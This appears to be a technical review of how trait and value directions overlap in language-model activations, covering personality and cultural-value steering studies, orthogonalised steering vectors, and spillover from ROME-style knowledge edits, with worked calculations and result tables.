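*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, from December 2025, used a different kind of estimate and got a different result. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in the roles of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. This gave each character five trait scores and a set of self-descriptions. They then gave the model these descriptions, had it answer ten unrelated questions in character, and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer, they used linear regression to find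 the direction that best predicted the scores. Directions for different traits had small inner products at layer 18, and results at the other layers were similar.

Regression removes the kind of mixing described above. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions and a correlation of 0.6 across the characters. Characters who differ by 1 in the first trait then differ by 0.6, on average, in the second, so differences of averages would have a cosine of 0.88. In the same network, regression with enough clean data would return w₁ and w₂, whose cosine is 0, because it finds a direction for each score that predicts that score and nothing else.

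In principle, regression also doesn't hide genuine overlap. If two feature directions have a cosine of c, the linear readouts that separate them perfectly have a cosine of −c, because each has to tilt away from the other feature. The low values in Llama 3.3 70B are the best evidence among these measurements that the Big Five have nearly orthogonal directions.

But the data were thin for this purpose. The researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same score before fitting the regression. Ten questions on a five-point scale allow only 41 different totals, so each trait had at most 41 data points in a layer with thousands of dimensions. With so few points, many directions fit the scores equally well, and each can pick up accidental differences between characters. If those differences vary from trait to trait, they would lower the inner products. The directions did separate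 adjectives at opposite ends of each trait, so they captured something about it, but this test doesn't show that the agreeableness direction ignores conscientious adjectives.

The study also looked for the directions along which activations varied most, without using the scores. These directions tended to align across traits, so the researchers asked whether personality consists of several independent factors or a shared structure with small deviations. Both could be true of one layer, as in the earlier example of five correlated traits.

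### Do values overlap when people hold them together?

If training merges correlated traits, the sign of their overlap should depend on how the traits occur together in the training text. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) compared spillover between values with a correlation in human survey data. It used two axes from the World Values Survey, which sociologists use to map national cultures: one runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression.

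The researchers used 600 dilemmas with two possible answers, half to estimate steering directions and half to test them. They measured a model's position on each axis from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. Their entanglement ratio is the movement along the untargeted axis divided by the movement along the targeted axis. A ratio of 0 means no spillover, and 1 means the model moved equally along both axes.

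The ratio was 0.72 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.77 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.81 for Qwen-3-4B. Pushing the models along either axis moved them along nearly the same path. In the survey, countries' positions on the two axes correlate at 0.474, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this relationship.

The two effects agree in direction, but their sizes are hard to compare. Unlike a correlation, the entanglement ratio depends on the units of each axis and ignores sign, so only the overlapping paths show that the two values moved together. A correlation across countries may also differ from the correlation across people, or across the sentences people write.

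Another possible explanation is the content of the test items. The survival axis includes the view that homosexuality is never justifiable, and the traditional axis includes the same view of abortion. Texts that contrast the ends of either axis probably also differ in general social conservatism. Both steering directions would then include social conservatism, even if the models could represent the two axes separately.

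The ratio was also not a fixed property of the directions. When the researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B a detailed profile of a person from the target country and steered with the same vector, the ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Without the profile, Llama's ratio also varied by setting, from 0.52 for legal dilemmas to 0.81 for workplace ones. An inner product between two fixed directions would be the same in both settings, so the rest of the variation must come from how the model uses them.

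### Human personality as a guide to sign

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) makes a similar comparison for the Big Five traits. According to the Big Two model, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together in people, as do extraversion and openness.

Blas and colleagues analysed 13 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. For each trait, they averaged activations over 500 first-person statements that expressed it and 500 that expressed its opposite. They then steered each model in ten steps, up to the highest useful strength, and scored its answers to short hypothetical situations on all five traits.

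A model matched the Big Two for a pair of traits only if all four correlations had the predicted sign. These correlations came from pushing the first trait up, the first down, the second up and the second down. All four had the predicted sign in 24 of 52 cases (46.15 per cent).

| Pair of traits | Big Two prediction | Matching models, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Rise together | 10 |
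| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Move in opposite directions | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Rise together | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Move in opposite directions | 1 |

The overall percentage is hard to interpret because the rate of matches expected by chance is uncertain. That rate would be 6 per cent if the four signs were independent coin flips and 50 per cent if they always agreed with one another. The differences between pairs are more informative. Agreeableness and conscientiousness usually rose together, as merging would predict if traits occur together in text as they do in people, but neuroticism and conscientiousness almost never matched the human pattern.

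That last result conflicts with the measurements in Qwen2.5-7B, where "calm" and "dependable" had the largest positive cosine that Feng and colleagues discuss, and steering the model toward nervousness made its text more careless. Both findings agree with the Big Two. Models trained on similar web text should have seen similar associations, so training text alone would not easily explain the disagreement. However, Feng and colleagues elicited traits with instructions and open questions, while Blas and colleagues used short statements about oneself. The anxious people in those statements might worry about doing things properly, which would pair neuroticism with conscientiousness.

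Scoring may have added to the problem. In their steering sweeps, Blas and colleagues scored the traits with classifiers trained on the same statements that defined the directions. If the agreeable statements also sounded conscientious, both the steering vector and the agreeableness score would mix the two traits.

The researchers also report a leakage statistic of 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma-3-12B. The statistic averages correlations, which measure how regularly two scores move together and not how far, so these figures do not mean that other traits moved 40 or 70 per cent as much as the target. When Qwen2.5-7B was steered towards nervousness, its nervousness and carelessness scores had a correlation of 0.99 across the four steering strengths, although carelessness moved only 18 per cent as much. The analysis also left out scores that did not change roughly in a straight line. Only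 56 per cent of the scores for non-target traits passed this test, compared with 96 per cent for target traits.

### Moral, grammatical and economic good

The mixed-contrast explanation doesn't account for a result obtained without steering directions. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse different meanings of "good". They took 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People rated the 68 sentences for morality and grammar, and the two ratings were nearly uncorrelated (0.05), as intended.

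Several models gave lower grammar ratings to sentences about immoral acts. The correlation between a model's grammar and morality ratings was 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.39 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.33 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.40 for Gemma-3-27B. Qwen2.5-7B rated a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. A second set of sentences described the same actions with cheap or expensive objects in the background. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated with morality at 0.73, much more strongly than with the actual price.

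Unpredictability does not seem to explain the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's moral and grammar ratings. Immoral and ungrammatical sentences might both be hard for a model to predict, but the correlation was still 0.40 when the researchers matched the sentences for predictability.

The confusion went mainly one way. Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with human moral ratings, while its moral ratings had one of 0.06 with human grammar ratings. Inner products are symmetric, so this might seem to rule out overlapping directions. It doesn't, because interference also depends on how much each feature varies. Suppose the two directions have a cosine of 0.2 and morality varies 2.5 times as much as grammar across the sentences. Then

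- the grammar readout is g + 0.2m, and its correlation with morality is 0.45;
- the morality readout is m + 0.2g, and its correlation with grammar is 0.08.

Here g and m are the activation levels for grammar and morality. A modest overlap can therefore produce the observed pattern if the moral differences are large. The moral sentences were extreme, ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer medicine.

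Cho and colleagues also estimated directions for each kind of good. Their grammar examples compared sentences such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday", which have the same moral content, so mixing is unlikely to have caused any overlap with morality. When they projected the test sentences onto the directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the moral and grammatical projections peaked at 0.75, at layer 21. The value directions did not predict unrelated properties, such as the sizes of animals, which suggests that the overlap was more than a general tendency of the layer.

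The researchers linked the directions to the ratings by reversing the moral component of Qwen2.5-7B's activations while the model rated economic value. At the best layer, the correlation between its ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Its grammar ratings also improved. Removing the component without reversing it had not given reliable results in their checks, which makes it harder to say how much of the confusion depended on this one direction.

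The finding resembles the failure that Prieto and colleagues expect from constructive interference on inputs with unusual correlations, since the test sentences were written to break any link between morality and grammar. This comparison assumes that such a link exists in training text, which is a guess. Cho and colleagues suspect that the word "good" is responsible, because it appears in similar contexts for all three kinds of value.

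A change of sign between layers complicates this account. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the moral and economic projections was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 at layer 17. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B showed the same reversal. Co-occurrence in text would predict the same sign at every layer. Mixed examples are also a poor explanation for the reversal, since the texts were the same at every layer.

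The other complication is that some models kept moral and grammatical good apart, at least in their ratings. Qwen3-32B's grammar ratings had a correlation of only 0.04 with human moral ratings, although its economic ratings still correlated with them at 0.34.

Cho and colleagues found no relationship between confusion and model size, and concluded that superposition was probably not the cause. The correlation between confusion and layer width was −0.05 for grammar and −0.10 for economic value. This is evidence against crowding, but crowding was already an unlikely cause of overlaps this large. It is weaker evidence against merged directions, because weight decay can merge correlated features even in a wide layer.

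### Do opposed values point in opposite directions?

If values behave like the mutually exclusive features in Elhage and colleagues' toy models, the directions for tradition and independence should be roughly opposite. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested a related prediction from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, on opposite sides.

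The researchers used 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart on a circle. Taken literally, the circle predicts a cosine of 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. They estimated a direction for each value in Qwen3.5-9B from 200 pairs of answers to the same questions, with one answer expressing the value and the other neutral, and held some pairs back for testing. They then compared the cosines for all 190 pairs of values with the predictions. The table gives the rank correlations for the base model and for the version trained to follow instructions.

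| Source of the directions | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Average differences between sparse autoencoder latents | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Average differences between activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Vector trained to favour answers that express the value | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The cosines from average differences therefore follow the circle to some extent. The researchers report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the best result, but this treats the 190 pairs as independent although they come from only 20 directions, so the real uncertainty is larger. The same pattern appeared more weakly with a second theory. In both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, directions from average differences had average cosines about 0.10 higher within families of moral foundations than between them.

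These cosines can't show whether opposed values point in opposite directions, because the researchers subtracted the average of all 20 directions before calculating them. Suppose the values form two groups of ten, with a cosine of 0.8 within each group and 0.4 between groups. All the directions point broadly the same way, so a push on any value raises every other one. Subtracting the average changes the cosine to 0.49 within groups and −0.54 between them, which makes the groups look opposed.

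Every contrast compared an answer that expressed a value with a neutral one, so all 20 directions could include a general tendency to express values. Subtracting this shared part shows which values are more alike, but a developer who steers with an original vector would still add the shared part.

The same caution applies to the steering results. For each pair, the researchers pushed one value and measured the change in how often the model chose answers that expressed the other. They then subtracted the average effect of each pushed value and the average change in each measured value before reporting that average-difference vectors raised compatible values and suppressed opposed ones. If a push raises a compatible value by 10 points and an opposed one by 2, subtracting their average of 6 leaves +4 and −4, so the opposed value looks suppressed even though it rose. The result supports the relative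 claim that spillover is greater between compatible values than between opposed ones.

That claim fits the idea that related values share directions, but it also fits the possibility that individual examples express several values. An argument for benevolence will often appeal to fairness too, and the researchers note that their arguments can express more than one value. When they repeated the analysis with a subset that favoured examples with a single label, the correlations fell but remained significant. The figure for the comparison with raw activations also fell, perhaps because the sample had changed. Some mixing could remain in the subset, because a text with a single label can still express several values.

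The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with a fixed geometry of values. Vectors trained directly on the model's choices steered the target value about as well as average differences did, but the cosines between them hardly followed the circle. Evidently, several different directions can produce the same change in a value, so the measured overlap between two values depends on which directions a researcher picks. The trained vectors still affected other values, but less predictably.

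Larger models in the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families matched the circle more closely than smaller ones. If crowding caused the pattern, the wider layers of larger models should have weakened it. Greater size may instead help a model represent how values relate, much as the city network in Prieto and colleagues' experiment arranged its cities like a map.

### Traits that are nearly always present

If dense traits get their own directions, the traits an assistant shows all the time should overlap least. Calmness and dependability are obvious candidates in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before any steering, Feng and colleagues' judge gave the model's replies an average of 96.1 out of 100 for calmness and 93.5 for dependability. Yet the cosine between the two traits' directions was 0.751.

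This is a weak test of the prediction, even though the result looks like a clear failure. Mixing of 0.45 in the examples would be enough to produce the cosine. Traits that hardly vary may also need only a bias rather than their own dimension. The scores measure replies from after the model had learned to act as an assistant, but its directions probably formed earlier.

Two of the studies compared models before and after instruction tuning. Cho and colleagues found significant correlations between moral, grammatical and economic projections in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families, so these overlaps must have formed during pretraining. Abootorabi and colleagues found that instruction tuning weakened the match with the circle of values in Qwen3.5-9B. Possibly the assistant's more uniform character left fewer differences between values for the network to maintain,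 but instruction tuning changes many things besides how often a value appears.

A proper test would compare the overlap between directions with how often the traits are active in pretraining text, separately and together. None of these studies measured those frequencies. Dang and colleagues instead used a survey of countries, Blas and colleagues a model of human personality, and Abootorabi and colleagues a theory of human values. Pretraining text can differ from all three. For example, a model trained on many novels about anxious perfectionists would learn to associate nervousness with care, regardless of how the two traits are related in people.

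## Whether spillover can be avoided when one trait is edited

Whether spillover can be avoided depends on what a developer wants to leave unchanged. Any vector added to a crowded layer will affect some other feature. A developer can usually protect a short list of traits, though the steering vector then has to be somewhat longer. But if the network has merged two traits into one component, no vector added at that layer can change one without changing the other.

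These statements follow from the spillover formula, which says that a push changes another trait's readout by the push's strength times the inner product of the push direction and that trait's readout direction. They apply to readouts in a single layer. Experiments that removed the overlap between steering vectors still found large side effects in what models wrote.

### Sparing every other feature

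Adding a vector v to the layer leaves the readout of feature j unchanged only if wⱼ·v = 0. If the directions of the other features span the space, meaning that every vector in it is a combination of them, only v = 0 meets this condition for every other feature. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the other directions would almost certainly span the space.

A trait with a dimension of its own is an exception, since a push along it leaves every other readout unchanged.

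For features that do share dimensions, one can calculate the least possible disturbance. Suppose the network spreads its features as evenly as the lower bound on total squared overlap allows. Adding a vector of length L then changes the n readouts by amounts whose squares add up to (n/m)L². Moving the target's readout by 1 takes a vector of length 1 or more, so the squared changes in the other readouts add up to at least

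n/m − 1

or about 23 in this example. A plain push along the target's own direction already achieves this minimum. Any other vector that moves the target as far is longer, so it can protect some features only by disturbing the rest more.

### Sparing a short list of traits

Suppose the target direction w₁ has a cosine of c with w₂, the direction of a trait that the developer wants to protect. Subtracting the overlapping part gives

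u = w₁ − c w₂

which is at right angles to w₂, because u·w₂ = c − c = 0. Its inner product with w₁ is 1 − c². To move the target's readout by a, the developer therefore adds

v = a (w₁ − c w₂) / (1 − c²)

which has a length of a/√(1 − c²). No shorter vector moves the target by a and leaves the protected readout alone. At a cosine of 0.6, it is 1.25 times as long as a plain push. The table also gives the effect on the rest of the layer in the example with 100,000 features.

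| Cosine with the protected trait | Length of the edit, compared with a plain push | Sum of squared changes in the other features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 26 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 37 |
| 0.75 | 1.51 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 127 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 1,226 |

To protect several traits at once, the developer subtracts the part of w₁ that a combination of their directions could produce. This works unless w₁ is itself such a combination, in which case nothing is left. Protecting thirty traits with unrelated directions would make the edit less than half a per cent longer in a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

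Avoiding spillover among the Big Five takes a longer edit because their measured directions overlap. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the cosine is 0.68 between openness and extraversion and −0.55 between neuroticism and agreeableness. Given that study's full set of cosines, protecting the other four traits lengthens an edit modestly, by a factor of 1.20 for conscientiousness, 1.23 for agreeableness and 1.53 for openness.

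However, compressing the directions can make it impossible to protect the other traits. The same study found that three principal components accounted for 93 to 96 per cent of the variance among the five trait directions in each of four models. If a developer kept only those three components, each direction would generally be a combination of the others, so no edit could change one trait without changing at least one of the others.

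The correction also depends on an accurate estimate of w₂. If the estimate is off by a vector of length 0.1, the readout of the protected trait can move by up to 0.1 times the length of the edit. For a target change of 1, this limit is 0.125 at a cosine of 0.6 and 0.71 at a cosine of 0.99.

### Traits stored as one component

When two traits share a merged component and nothing else, w₁ and w₂ coincide. Their cosine is 1, so the corrected vector has zero length and rescaling it doesn't help.

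Two traits that overlap at one layer may be separate at another. In the sycophancy experiments of Vennemeyer and colleagues, the directions for agreeing with true and false claims nearly coincided in early layers but had separated by layer 25. An edit at layer 25 could target one kind of agreement, while an edit at an early layer would change both. Choosing a different layer won't help if no layer represents honesty separately from agreeableness.

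A developer could also apply the push in only some conversations. This limits where the two traits change, but they still change together.

### When the correction creates spillover

The corrected vector protects a trait only if later layers read it along w₂. As Shi and colleagues note, a readout direction can differ from the feature's own direction.

If two features have unit directions w₁ and w₂ with a cosine of 0.6, in a layer with more dimensions than features, adding w₁ − 0.6w₂ raises the first feature's activation by 1 and lowers the second's by 0.6. A readout along w₂ doesn't change, because the first feature's overlap with w₂ adds back the 0.6. But a network could also learn a readout at right angles to w₁ that responds only to the second feature. With that readout, adding w₁ alone causes no spillover, while adding w₁ − 0.6w₂ lowers the second trait by 60 per cent as much as it raises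 the first.

For pairs such as "nervous" and "careless" in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, the side effect was much smaller than the cosine of 0.6 implied. Subtracting 0.6 of the careless direction would probably overcorrect and make the text more careful than before. A developer would do better to measure the side effect of the unmodified push first and subtract only enough to cancel it.

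### What a bias can hide

So far, the calculations treat every change in a readout as spillover, but in the toy model a negative bias can hide small positive changes in inactive features. If the bias is −0.1 and nothing else interferes, an edit of strength a at an overlap of c has no visible effect until

a c > 0.1

The edit reaches the threshold at a strength of about 6.7 when the overlap is 0.015, which is typical of crowding, and at about 0.17 when the overlap is 0.6. Beyond the threshold, the overlapping feature becomes active and grows in proportion to any further increase in the edit's strength.

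The typical overlap underestimates how much spillover crowding can cause across a whole layer, because some features overlap with the target more than others. Suppose the 100,000 features are all inactive, each with a bias of −0.1, and their overlaps with the target follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0153. A push of 1 then activates essentially none of them, a push of 2 activates about 50, and a push of 5 activates nearly 10,000. A similar effect might help explain why strong steering makes text less coherent, though nobody has shown this.

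The bias gives no such protection to features that are already active, as traits that tend to appear together often are.

### A bias that fits only the usual level

A bias can also compensate for interference that is nearly constant. Suppose honesty and agreeableness have a cosine of 0.6, and the model is almost always agreeable at a level of about 0.7. Agreeableness then adds about 0.42 to the honesty readout, and training can cancel this with a bias of −0.42. If agreeableness has a standard deviation of only 0.05, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.03, so there is little pressure during training to separate the two directions further.

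A developer now lowers agreeableness by 0.5. Agreeableness then adds only 0.12 to the honesty readout, but the bias still subtracts 0.42, so a true honesty level of 0.8 reads as 0.5. The edit moves agreeableness ten standard deviations from its usual level, far outside the range that the bias suited. A trait that hardly varies can therefore overlap heavily with others while causing little error during training, and still cause large spillover when someone edits it.

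Raising the bias by 0.3 would restore the correct reading of honesty in this example. Adding a constant vector v shifts each readout by a constant amount, wⱼ·v, so subtracting that amount from each bias cancels the spillover for every feature in the toy model, however crowded the layer is. The impossibility of sparing every feature applies only to edits that change nothing but the activations. A developer could not apply this correction directly to a language model, which has no known list of readouts with one bias each. The correction would also fail if the edit's strength varied between inputs, because a constant cannot cancel a varying shift.

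### Steering with orthogonal vectors

The most direct test of whether removing overlap removes spillover comes from Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*. They started with Big Five directions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and compared the originals (C0) with five modified sets:

- C1 rescales all five directions together to reduce what they share.
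- C2 takes the traits one at a time and subtracts from each direction its overlap with those before it.
- C3 removes the overlap only for pairs with a cosine above a threshold of 0.5 in size.
- C4 uses the same threshold but removes half of the overlap.
- C5 replaces the five directions with an orthogonal set, treating all traits alike.

They steered each trait up and down at a fixed strength and asked GPT-4o-mini to rate answers to personality questions from 1 to 5. The effect on a trait is the rating after steering up minus the rating after steering down, so it can be at most 4. The table shows the effect on the target trait and the size of the largest effect on any other trait, each averaged over the five target traits. The remaining cosines are for the Llama model.

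| Scheme | Largest cosine left | Llama, target | Llama, largest side effect | Ministral, target | Ministral, largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Unchanged | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| C1 | 0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| C2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| C3 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| C4 | 0.53 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C5 | 0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Removing the overlap between the vectors did not remove the spillover. With the orthogonal C5 vectors, steering the Llama model's openness changed openness by 2.9 points, extraversion by 3.0, agreeableness by 2.7 and neuroticism by −3.0. Across all traits, the average side effect under C5 was 2.2 points, about 70 per cent of the average effect on the targeted trait. Results were almost the same under C1, which was meant as a milder treatment but also left no measurable overlap.

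Raising openness or agreeableness in either model also raised the other favourable traits and lowered neuroticism. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves a model along a broad social axis rather than a single trait. The neuroticism vector barely changed Ministral's neuroticism under any scheme, perhaps because later training had suppressed the trait.

The modified vectors also made the writing less fluent. Under C3 to C5, the fluency scores for openness fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. Extraversion had the largest drop. The comparison uses fluency scores from the team's earlier study, so other differences between the two sets of runs may have contributed. The researchers attribute the drop to the traits sharing components needed for fluent text.

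*Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the earlier study, reports that steering had substantially less effect when the trait vectors were made strictly orthogonal, so it removed overlap only between traits whose vectors had a cosine above 0.5. Some of this loss follows from the geometry. If the vectors keep the same length after correction, their effect on the target trait falls to between 65 per cent (openness) and 83 per cent (conscientiousness) of the effect without correction. A developer could make up for this by steering more strongly, but the model's output might become less coherent first.

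### Why the side effects remained

C5 makes the five steering vectors orthogonal to one another, but each can still overlap with the other traits' *original* directions, so C5 doesn't quite test the corrected vector. If two original directions have a cosine of 0.6, symmetric orthogonalisation reduces the overlap, but a push along the new first vector still moves the second trait's original readout a third as much as the first's. In the Llama model, the C5 vectors retained 83 to 94 per cent of the original signal. If these figures are cosines between the new and old vectors, each new vector had a typical cosine of about 0.17 to 0.28 with the other four original directions.

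C5 is a better test of the idea that mixed examples cause the overlap. If the examples for two traits mix two orthogonal features to the same degree, symmetric orthogonalisation recovers them exactly, and the spillover should disappear. The spillover fell only slightly, so equal mixing between pairs of orthogonal features cannot fully explain it.

The one-at-a-time scheme, C2, comes closer to testing the corrected vector, because the trait it handles last gets a vector at right angles to all four of the other original directions, as the correction requires. In the Llama model, every C2 vector changed at least one other trait by 1.9 points or more, so the correction left a large side effect whichever trait came last.

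C2 nevertheless reduced spillover for some traits. The average side effect in the Llama model was 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 under C5. The conscientiousness vector changed openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by no more than 0.22 points, although it changed extraversion by 2.3. The conscientiousness and extraversion vectors each moved their own trait in the wrong direction, which is why the average target effect in the table is only 0.5. A developer could reverse those two vectors. In Ministral, C2 reduced the average side effect only from 1.7 to 1.6.

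Differences this small may be noise. Nearly all the published figures are multiples of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth, which suggests that each average covers only eight to ten answers. The steering was also strong enough to move most targets by about 3 points out of a possible 4. At that strength, a side effect can reach the end of the scale even if the underlying spillover is well below 100 per cent. Repeating the comparison with weaker steering would show whether orthogonal vectors reduce spillover before the scores saturate.

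Spillover can also arise through the text the model generates. When the earlier study steered a Llama model towards low conscientiousness and asked about an essay for a test, the model proposed to "just wing it" but then wrote "My brain hurts!" and predicted that it would fail. A judge would also rate this answer high in neuroticism. Once the model has written one distressed sentence, it continues consistently with it, so steering that affects only the target trait at one layer can still affect other traits later in the answer.

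If traits are summaries of narrower features, even a perfect correction can leave visible changes. In the example where agreeableness and honesty each consist of ten features and share three, their cosine is 0.3. The corrected vector raises each shared feature by 0.7 units and lowers each of honesty's other seven features by 0.3 units. These changes cancel in the honesty readout, since 3 × 0.7 = 7 × 0.3. But the model would hedge more and, for instance, admit fewer mistakes, and a judge might weight these changes unequally.

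The negative result is therefore evidence that the overlap between two trait directions, measured by their cosine, is not the main cause of spillover. It doesn't settle whether the traits are in superposition. Side effects that remain after the overlap is removed could come from later layers, the text or the judge, so they don't establish superposition. But superposition is still possible, because the vectors were estimates and later layers may use other directions for the traits.

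### Moving several traits at once

Removing overlap has worked better for setting several traits together. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, trained a classifier to recognise each trait in a model's activations and used its weights as that trait's steering vector. Their method, sequential adaptive steering, trains the classifiers in order, each on a mixture of normal activations and activations shifted by random amounts along the earlier vectors.

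The random shifts carry no information about the new trait, so a classifier whose direction overlapped with an earlier vector would pick them up as noise. Training therefore favours a direction at right angles to the earlier ones. The cosines between vectors were much smaller than with independent training, where extraversion and openness were highly correlated.

The researchers then tried to raise extraversion and neuroticism and to lower agreeableness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

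| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Independent vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential vectors | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The sequential vectors moved all three traits further and damaged the text less. Scores on two general benchmarks, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, were unchanged. The choice of layer also mattered, since steering at random layers hardly moved the traits in the intended directions.

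The spillover formula may explain why independent vectors interfere in this combination. With the cosines from *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, raising neuroticism by 1 lowers extraversion by 0.46, and lowering agreeableness by 1 lowers it by another 0.25. If extraversion is also raised by 1, its net increase is about 0.3. This is only an illustration, because Hoppe and colleagues estimated their vectors differently and added them at different layers.

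Their experiment doesn't show that editing one trait leaves the others unchanged. The three requested changes could compensate for one another's side effects, whereas a developer who edits only agreeableness wants every other score to stay the same. The researchers also aimed to keep openness and conscientiousness neutral and report minimal interference between traits, but testing each vector alone and scoring all five traits would answer the question more directly.

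### Interference when weights change

The effect of a weight change depends on the layer's input, so editing weights might be more selective than adding the same vector to every token. Research on *knowledge editing*, which changes single facts in a trained model, provides the clearest analysis of when it is.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out how such edits interfere. Methods such as ROME treat a weight matrix W as a memory that maps an input vector k, called a key, to an output Wk. To change the output for k to y, ROME replaces W with

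W + δ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where δ = y − Wk is the intended change and C sums up how all the stored keys vary and overlap. For another key k′, the output changes by

p δ, where p = kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k

The coefficient p plays the same role as the inner product in steering. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that gets no interference, which happens only if that key is at right angles to k after *whitening*, a transformation that makes the keys vary equally in all directions.

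With more keys than dimensions, the keys cannot all be at right angles. If there are N keys in m dimensions, the formula implies that the squared coefficients for all the other keys add up to N/m − 1 for a typical edit, the same expression as for steering in an evenly packed layer. ROME's formula already gives the edit that disturbs the stored outputs least overall, so a different choice of weights within the same matrix could shift interference between keys but not reduce the total.

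Hu and colleagues measured these coefficients in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and several generations of Llama. They found overlap at every layer they examined. Most coefficients were close to zero, but a few were large, and the coefficients were smaller in larger models. Hu and colleagues call this overlap superposition. Prieto and colleagues define the term more strictly and also require that a decoder can recover the separate pieces of knowledge.

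Interference also accumulates over repeated edits. If each of 100 edits changes an unrelated output by 1 per cent of δ, the total change is as large as one full edit when the changes are all in the same direction, and about a tenth as large when their directions are random. Repeated edits to make a model less agreeable would be closer to the same-direction case, because they would push similar outputs the same way.

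Applying this to traits requires inferring what their keys are like. A fact about one person has a fairly specific key, which appears when the text mentions that person. Agreeableness can affect almost any reply, so an edit to it would have to change the outputs for many keys, and there would be fewer unrelated keys whose outputs it could leave unchanged. An edit to a narrower behaviour, such as giving in when a user repeats a false claim, might have a more specific key.

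### Larger edits and damaged geometry

In the interference formula, the effect of an edit is proportional to its size. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, that the effect rose much more sharply. They trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 artificial entities arranged in three unrelated circles. Each fact stated which entity came one to four steps before or after another in one of the circles. The model's internal representations formed rings that matched these circles.

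The researchers then used ROME to replace a true fact with a false one. The new answer was one to four steps from the old one. The table shows what happened to facts from a circle that the algorithm was meant to preserve. The distortion score is the change in distances between entity representations, relative to the original distances.

| Steps between old and new answer | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Distortion score |
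|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Going from one step to two increased the distortion more than elevenfold, although the intended change in the output should roughly double if neighbouring entities have similar representations. The model also lost most of its accuracy on facts unrelated to the edit. Other editing methods also caused more distortion at larger distances. Even correcting facts that the model had learned wrongly lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average, in the edited circle and in the other two.

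Distortion and lost accuracy were strongly correlated across the corrective edits (r² = 0.905). Nishi and colleagues believe that superposition contributes to the damage, because a single edit could disrupt unrelated facts stored in overlapping subspaces. They did not test the role of superposition separately, and they describe the link between distortion and lost accuracy as strong evidence but not proof.

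An experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct changed the order of the months with 36 edits, applied in batches of four. Larger displacements distorted the model's ring-shaped representation of the months more and gradually lowered its score on a reasoning benchmark. The decline was less abrupt than in the small model, so the small model's jump between one step and two may not be typical of language models.

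These edits are a hard test because they change one fact but leave the facts that imply it in place. A developer editing a trait would more often fine-tune the model on many consistent examples. Still, the results suggest checking abilities unrelated to the trait at several edit sizes, since a small edit with few side effects may have many when it is doubled in size.

If a layer has merged agreeableness and honesty, fine-tuning on examples in which one appears without the other could also teach the network to represent the difference again, which adding a vector cannot do. The examples would also have to include kind replies that correct the user and blunt replies that mislead. If every honest reply were blunt, the training would replace one correlation with another.
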